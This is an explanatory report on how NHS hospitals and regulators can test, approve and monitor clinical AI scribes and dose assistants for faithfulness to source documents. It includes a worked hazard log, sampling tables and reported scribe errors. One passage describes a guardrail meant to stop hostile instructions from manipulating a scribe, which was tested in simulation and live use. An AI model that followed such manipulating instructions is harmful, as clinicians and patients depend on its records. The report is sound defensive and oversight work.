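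NYU's tool now attaches citations to the facts in its drafts so that doctors can check them against the clinical notes. Small and colleagues ran their experiment before that change, so it can't show whether the citations help. Good evidence is lacking on how often clinicians open such citations, although a supplier could easily collect it by logging clicks.

A link to a 40-page guideline helps little, because the nurse still has to search for the dose. A link to the exact line removes the search but still needs a click. If the line appears beside the answer, the nurse sees "4 g" next to "maximum 3 g a day" even if she didn't doubt the answer. This is the best default for a single dose because it takes little space, but it is less practical for a discharge summary, where each sentence may draw on several notes.

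Highlighting the numbers in both texts should make that mismatch stand out, but it could hide a misattribution. If the answer wrongly takes its 2 g dose from the rule for patients under 50 kg, the highlighted figures will match and a hurried reader may assume the dose is right. The software should therefore highlight the weight limit too. Highlighting only the sentences a program flags as doubtful may also lead readers to skip the rest. In the ClinTrace study, the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences contained fewer than half of the poorly supported ones.

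A hospital can test these designs by planting the same errors in practice cases and randomly assigning clinicians to different displays. By the sample-size formula used for AutoMedica's trial, a test with a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 60% needs about 56 planted errors per display, and more if the same few clinicians review them all.

### Clinicians make errors without AI too

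Supporters of these tools reply that records made without them also contain errors. A US survey cited in *MEDEC* (2024) found that one in five patients who read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those thought it was serious. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* puts error rates in radiology reports as high as 15% to 20% in busy Chinese hospitals, with 3% to 5% of those errors posing a real risk to patients. If those are rates per report, between 1 in 220 and 1 in 100 reports contain a dangerous error. During the MHRA's second phase, some experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy themselves.

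In direct comparisons, AI and clinician summaries have been fairly similar in accuracy. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers found 12 inaccuracies in clinicians' summaries of simulated primary care records and 11 in the AI summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness, although both reviewers trusted the doctors' version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%.

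The reply is a fair objection to anyone who demands perfection, but these comparisons concern summaries, and a nurse without an assistant may look up the correct dose in the protocol. Human mistakes also tend to be scattered, whereas a model whose training strongly favours 4 g can give the same wrong answer to every nurse who asks. The most useful comparison is between final records made with and without the tool, after clinicians' usual checks. The emergency trial made that comparison and found no seriously consequential discrepancy in either group, but a trial of 117 children is too small to detect a rare wrong dose.

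## Approving a system for use and monitoring it afterwards

A hospital has to decide whether to use an assistant before anyone knows how often it will show a wrong dose on the wards. In England, medical device law covers the assistant only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, while the NHS's clinical safety standards cover it either way. Neither sets a minimum score for faithfulness, so the hospital has to judge whether the test results, used as evidence in a written safety argument, are good enough.

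### When software is a medical device

Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) applies this definition to AI scribes through nine examples. A scribe is not a device if a clinician reviews its output and it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a discharge letter from existing information, or suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses, even with an on-screen disclaimer to the contrary, or if it orders tests without asking a clinician.

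Two of the examples describe scribes with identical functions, but one is a device solely because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The error rate does not affect the classification, so a scribe that put the wrong drug in every tenth note could stay outside device law if its manufacturer made no such claim.

The guidance is less useful to makers of guideline assistants. Software that only reproduces a medical text in digital form isn't a device. Decision support software may not count as one either if it only gives reference information to professionals who rely on their own knowledge. A tool that displays the 3 g line from the protocol would therefore probably not be a device, but one that calculates a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function probably would. An assistant that rewrites the protocol in its own words is harder to classify, so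 its maker should ask the MHRA before launch.

Devices fall into Class I, IIa, IIb or III, in order of rising risk. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called an approved body must certify the product. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare that they meet the rules themselves, as TORTUS had done for its scribe by February 2026, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. Nobody verifies the stated purpose of a Class I device when it enters the market. Class I registration therefore doesn't show that anyone outside the company has tested the product's faithfulness.

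The July guidance identifies hallucination as a known hazard of generative AI and says manufacturers should reduce such risks through design before relying on warnings. It does not specify an acceptable rate of hallucination.

Doctors' organisations objected. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) argued that regulators could end up treating similar products differently because of their marketing, and that a summary which informs a diagnosis is in effect decision support. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports other critics' complaint that the MHRA is relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The RCP's first objection has force, because a missing "not" does the same harm however the product is marketed. But device status alone would change little for a scribe placed in Class I, because its manufacturer would still assess its own product.

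### The NHS safety standards

DCB0129 is the clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 is the standard for the hospitals and practices that use it. Under both standards, a clinical safety officer oversees the work. The supplier and the hospital each write a safety case and keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what they have done about it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises hospitals to ask for the supplier's safety case and for evidence of the product's error and omission rates, gathered with the kinds of clinicians who will use it.

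A supplier that has followed ISO 14971 still has to complete DCB0129, which the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes as a legal requirement. However, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since changed the underlying duty to "must comply" and allowed it to cover IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers in future versions of the standards.

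The 2018 standards also predate clinical language models. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in the first half of 2025, and all of them named AI governance as a critical gap. The groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. NHS England is now revising both standards.

Hospitals can't rely on the national list of scribe suppliers in place of their own checks, because suppliers certify themselves for the list and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. Calling a project a pilot doesn't remove the duties. NHS England limits scribe pilots to four months.

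### A hazard-log entry for a contradicted dose

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's hazard log to track each hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. The invented entry below does this for the 3 g protocol. In it, a hospital wants to start with two wards, where nurses look up about 400 doses a month. Severity and likelihood use scales like CREOLA's, where "major" can mean one death.

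| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | H-07, version 3, 1 December 2026 |
| Hazard | The assistant shows a maximum dose that contradicts the current protocol, such as 4 g a day of Drug A instead of 3 g |
| Causes | The model answers from memory; the search finds last year's edition; the model uses the line for another drug or patient group |
| Possible harm | Overdose for as long as staff follow the answer; in the worst case, fatal liver failure |
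| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood medium. The assistant gave 9 wrong doses in 300 altered-number cases, one for each protocol |
| Controls in the software | The dose comes from a field that a pharmacist has approved; the screen shows the whole rule and the patient's weight |
| Controls on the ward | Staff remove old editions from the index on the day of replacement; nurses learn to read the displayed rule before acting |
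| Evidence after the controls | No wrong doses in the same 300 cases; none in 1,200 questions sampled at random from those nurses had put to the pharmacy; nurses noticed 26 of 40 errors planted in practice cases |
| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood low |
| Decision | Acceptable on two wards; not yet acceptable for the whole hospital |
| Monitoring | A pharmacist checks every dose answer during the pilot; any wrong dose reopens this entry |
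| Owner and review date | Clinical safety officer, 1 March 2027 |

The severity stays at "major" after the controls, unlike in SmartGuideline's risk score, because the controls only make a wrong dose rarer. The entry also needs the 1,200 ordinary questions, because cases with altered numbers can't show how often errors will occur in daily use.

With no errors in those 1,200 answers, the rule of three puts the error rate below 0.25%, if errors are independent. At that upper bound, there would be one wrong dose a month across the two wards. If nurses noticed 65% of them, as in the practice cases, they would miss about one every three months. In a whole hospital with 8,000 questions a month, there could be 20 wrong doses a month, and nurses would miss seven. The test result can therefore be good enough for a pilot but not for a full launch.

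The hospital can also start from a target and calculate how many test cases it needs. If it will accept no more than one wrong dose on screen a month, and staff ask 8,000 questions a month, the error rate has to be below 1 in 8,000. Showing that before launch would take 24,000 test cases without a wrong dose. Few hospitals could assemble that many, so a small launch with close checking is a practical way to collect the rest.

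The supplier can write most of this hazard log entry under DCB0129, but only the hospital knows whether its staff remove old protocols on time or read the displayed rule. The hospital has to add those causes and controls to its own DCB0160 log.

The log then serves as evidence in the safety case for a stated use, here "adult maximum doses from current protocols, for nurses on two wards". A reviewer should look for evidence for each step of the argument: that the answers match the protocols, that the protocols are right, that nurses notice some of the remaining errors, and that the hospital would find out if performance got worse. A common weakness will be reporting an average faithfulness score, such as 0.995, instead of a count of wrong doses.

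### The United States and the European Union

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient details or guidelines, and give its recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

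The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. The change matters for dose questions, which usually have one right answer.

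The last condition concerns whether the clinician can check the basis of an answer, not whether the answer is faithful to its source, so an assistant could appear to meet it while giving wrong doses. Suppose the nurse sees "4 g a day" with a link to the 3 g protocol. She can review the protocol, but the 4 g came from the model's memory, so the protocol isn't the basis of the answer. The condition only makes sense if the displayed source is the one the model used. A supplier that relies on the exemption should therefore be able to produce results from conflict cases, although the FDA's guidance doesn't call for them.

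European device law is stricter about decision software. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. The class rises to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess software in any of these classes. The EU rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so an assistant that needs no independent assessment in Great Britain might need one there.

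The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI devices that need such an assessment. The devices must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and how the manufacturer measured it. The design must also help users stay aware of automation bias. These duties don't yet apply in late 2026. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for these devices, and EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone it by a year.

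| Rule or guidance | What it requires or advises about errors | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA guidance on scribes | Reduce known hazards, including hallucination, by design | None |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Record hazards, controls and remaining risk | None |
| NHS England guidance on scribes | Obtain evidence on errors and omissions; define accuracy measures locally | None |
| US exemption for decision support | Let the professional review the basis of the advice | None |
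| EU Medical Device Regulation | Show that benefits outweigh risks | None |
| EU AI Act | Reach "appropriate" accuracy and state it in the instructions | None |

None of the six specifically requires a system's output to agree with a source document. A single legal limit on errors would be hard to write because the error rate depends so much on whether it is measured per claim, per answer or per note. Regulators could more easily require every supplier to report the number of wrong doses per thousand answers about doses, along with the number of cases tested. Until a regulator does, each hospital has to set its own limit and write it into the contract.

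### A safeguard that worked only in tests

The second phase of the AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, gives a good reason not to base approval on laboratory results alone. TORTUS tested two safety mechanisms on its scribe, first in a controlled virtual environment and then on real consultations in a shadow run, in which software processes live data alongside the normal service.

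One mechanism, called the Shell, finds and removes hallucinated content. The MHRA reports that it remained effective in live use. The other, the Context Guardrail, is meant to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. It significantly reduced content outside the product's intended purpose in the virtual tests, but had no significant effect in live use because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the model.

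The guardrail may still be worth having in case someone attacks the system. But a hospital that had approved the scribe because of the guardrail's test results would have gained almost nothing from the guardrail in ordinary clinics. Before accepting a supplier's evidence for a control, an assessor should ask which cause of error the test cases contained and how often it occurs on the wards.

TORTUS also looked for content outside the scribe's intended purpose, such as a suggested diagnosis in a tool meant only for documentation. The team detected possible examples in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. The MHRA's report doesn't identify which guardrail produced the fall, but the Context Guardrail seems unlikely to have done so, given its results in live use.

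If a patient describes tiredness and the scribe adds "likely iron deficiency anaemia", the addition is unsupported and also close to a diagnosis, which matters under device law. Under the July guidance, such an unintended output doesn't by itself give the product a new legal purpose, but the MHRA still expects manufacturers to design their systems to behave consistently with the stated purpose.

The scribe's precision in live use was 0.989. If that means 98.9% of statements were supported, a note with 25 statements would have about a 24% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. Participants at the phase 2 workshop in February 2026 pointed out that a low error rate can still affect many patients once a product is widely used, and that a mistake about an allergy matters more than most.

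The team on NHS England's Safe Summarisation project wrote a predetermined change control plan for use after launch. This kind of plan lists the changes a manufacturer expects to make and the tests each one must pass. The team's plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. For each, it defines what triggers a review, what evidence the team needs and who approves the change. The team continuously monitors hallucination, groundedness and completeness, and a change that fails the thresholds for these measures can't go ahead.

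This is the closest of the examples here to a faithfulness limit, and the developer set it for its own product. The project also confirmed that a model judge isn't enough on its own. The US FDA can already authorise such change plans. Draft UK regulations published in 2026 also include them, but only for products that an approved body oversees, which excludes Class I scribes and anything that isn't a device.

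### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, started looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), draws on an April YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and on experiences sent in by members of the public. The poll covered awareness and support, so it can't show how often scribes make mistakes. *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* (Pickover, 2026) reports that patients would rather their GP didn't use a scribe in some kinds of appointment. Healthwatch England called on regulators to set best-practice standards.

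The errors received wide attention at the end of August. A scribe dropped the first word of one patient's test result, "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this case and three others that Healthwatch England collected. One scribe replaced a drug name with a similar one. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

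The four cases include contradictions, an omission and an unsupported addition. In each, a plausible note apparently got past the clinician who should have reviewed it. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because Healthwatch England collected complaints and has no count of correct notes. The published accounts also don't establish whether each mistake came from the speech recognition or the language model. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that none is regulated as a device, which conflicts with TORTUS's Class I declaration.

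Gefen (2026) describes an Australian case in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*. In 2026 a woman who had had surgery for kidney stones read the letter her urologist had sent to her family doctor. It said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them, and she feared the letter would damage her claim for a workplace injury. After she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but couldn't determine exactly how the statement had got there.

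Keeping the recording, transcript and first draft would probably have settled the question. If the transcript already mentioned mushrooms, the error came from speech recognition. If it didn't, either the language model or a person had added them, and the first draft would show which. Hospitals need to agree with the supplier how long to keep this material, within the limits set by data protection law.

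### The national commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under its main proposal, a new model would start with a restricted authorisation and be used under close supervision until it had proved safe in real use. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring of AI devices, a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular product, and stronger enforcement powers.

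HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's view that regulators have only a limited understanding of the risks and benefits of many self-declared Class I products, and that some may need more oversight before use. The Commission wants more regular performance reports from manufacturers, fines for those that break the law, and contracts that state which risks the supplier controls and which the hospital controls.

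These proposals fit the evidence on faithfulness well, since a staged launch deals with rare errors that no practical test can rule out. But they are only recommendations, and the main ones do not include a numerical error limit. A cross-government response was still pending when the Commission published its report. The third phase of the AI Airlock, which the MHRA launched on 6 October 2026, focuses on monitoring devices after they reach the market.

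### A monitoring procedure

Hospitals can act before any new law is passed. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to make sure that their contracts let them monitor performance, audit the supplier and deal with changes, including at each model update. NHS England's scribing guidance also advises hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's. The procedure below applies this advice to the protocol assistant, and most of it also suits scribes and summaries.

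**Sampling.** During the pilot, a pharmacist compares every dose answer with the current protocol. After a wider launch, software can still check the numbers in every answer, while a pharmacist reads a random sample each month, whether or not the software has flagged anything. A sample of 300 distinguishes fairly well between an acceptable system and one that has got much worse:

| Wrong doses in a sample of 300 | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
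|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| One | 22% | 15% |
| Two or more | 4% | 80% |

The hospital should investigate a single wrong dose, since it could come from either system. If it finds two or more in a month, it should suspend dose answers until it knows the cause. If the error rate is acceptable, this rule would suspend them needlessly in about one month in 27. The sample is too small to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the hospital also needs a second, smaller sample of the riskiest answers, such as those about new drugs, children or recently changed protocols.

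For a scribe, a clinician takes the pharmacist's role and compares the signed note and the original draft with the transcript. The reviewer should also listen to the audio for part of the sample, because transcription errors can't be found from the transcript alone. The reviewer should also record how much time colleagues spent on each draft, because they may check less carefully as they come to trust the product.

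**Retesting.** A fixed set of conflict cases should run automatically every week in a separate copy of the system. Model providers can change a hosted model without the hospital noticing, and a sudden shift in the answers to unchanged questions would reveal it. Planned changes need more:

| Change | What to retest before release |
|---|---|
| Model, or its settings | The full test set, with repeated runs and all conflict cases |
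| Prompt | The full test set, since small changes in wording can have large effects |
| A protocol | Every changed dose and threshold, plus a check that the old edition has gone |
| Search software or the way it cuts up documents | Whether it finds the right passages with their conditions, then the full test set |
| Model judge or number check | Its detection rate for planted errors of each type |
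| New ward, user group or feature | The hazard log, and whether the product is now a medical device |

After each round of testing, the tester should replace a few of the cases withheld from the supplier. A release goes ahead only if the clinical safety officer signs the updated hazard log. The old version of the system should remain ready to restore.

A nurse who notices that an answer gives 4 g where the protocol gives 3 g needs a button on the same screen to report it. The button should also save the question, the answer, the retrieved passages, the protocol edition, and the model and prompt versions. Staff first make sure the patient is safe and correct the record, then search the log for everyone else who received the same answer.

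The report goes to the supplier and into the hospital's incident system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. If the product is a medical device, the hospital should also report the incident to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. The manufacturer must by law report serious incidents, including events that might have led to death or serious deterioration, so a tenfold overdose that a nurse caught in time could qualify. Patients also need a way to report problems, because they seem to have been the first to notice them in several of the published cases.

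Before launch, the hospital should decide who can switch the assistant off at any hour without the supplier's permission. Grounds for immediate suspension include a dosing error that staff can reproduce even though the source protocol is correct, an untested model change, and the loss of the logs needed to trace errors. Often it will be enough to turn off the written answers and show nurses the relevant page of the protocol instead. If the search is at fault, staff go back to the document library, which must therefore stay available and familiar to them.

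The hospital can switch the assistant back on only after the error has been explained and corrected and the assistant has passed every case in the full test set, including new cases modelled on the incident. If the supplier can't explain a repeated wrong dose, the hospital should leave dose questions switched off, even if the assistant answers everything else well.
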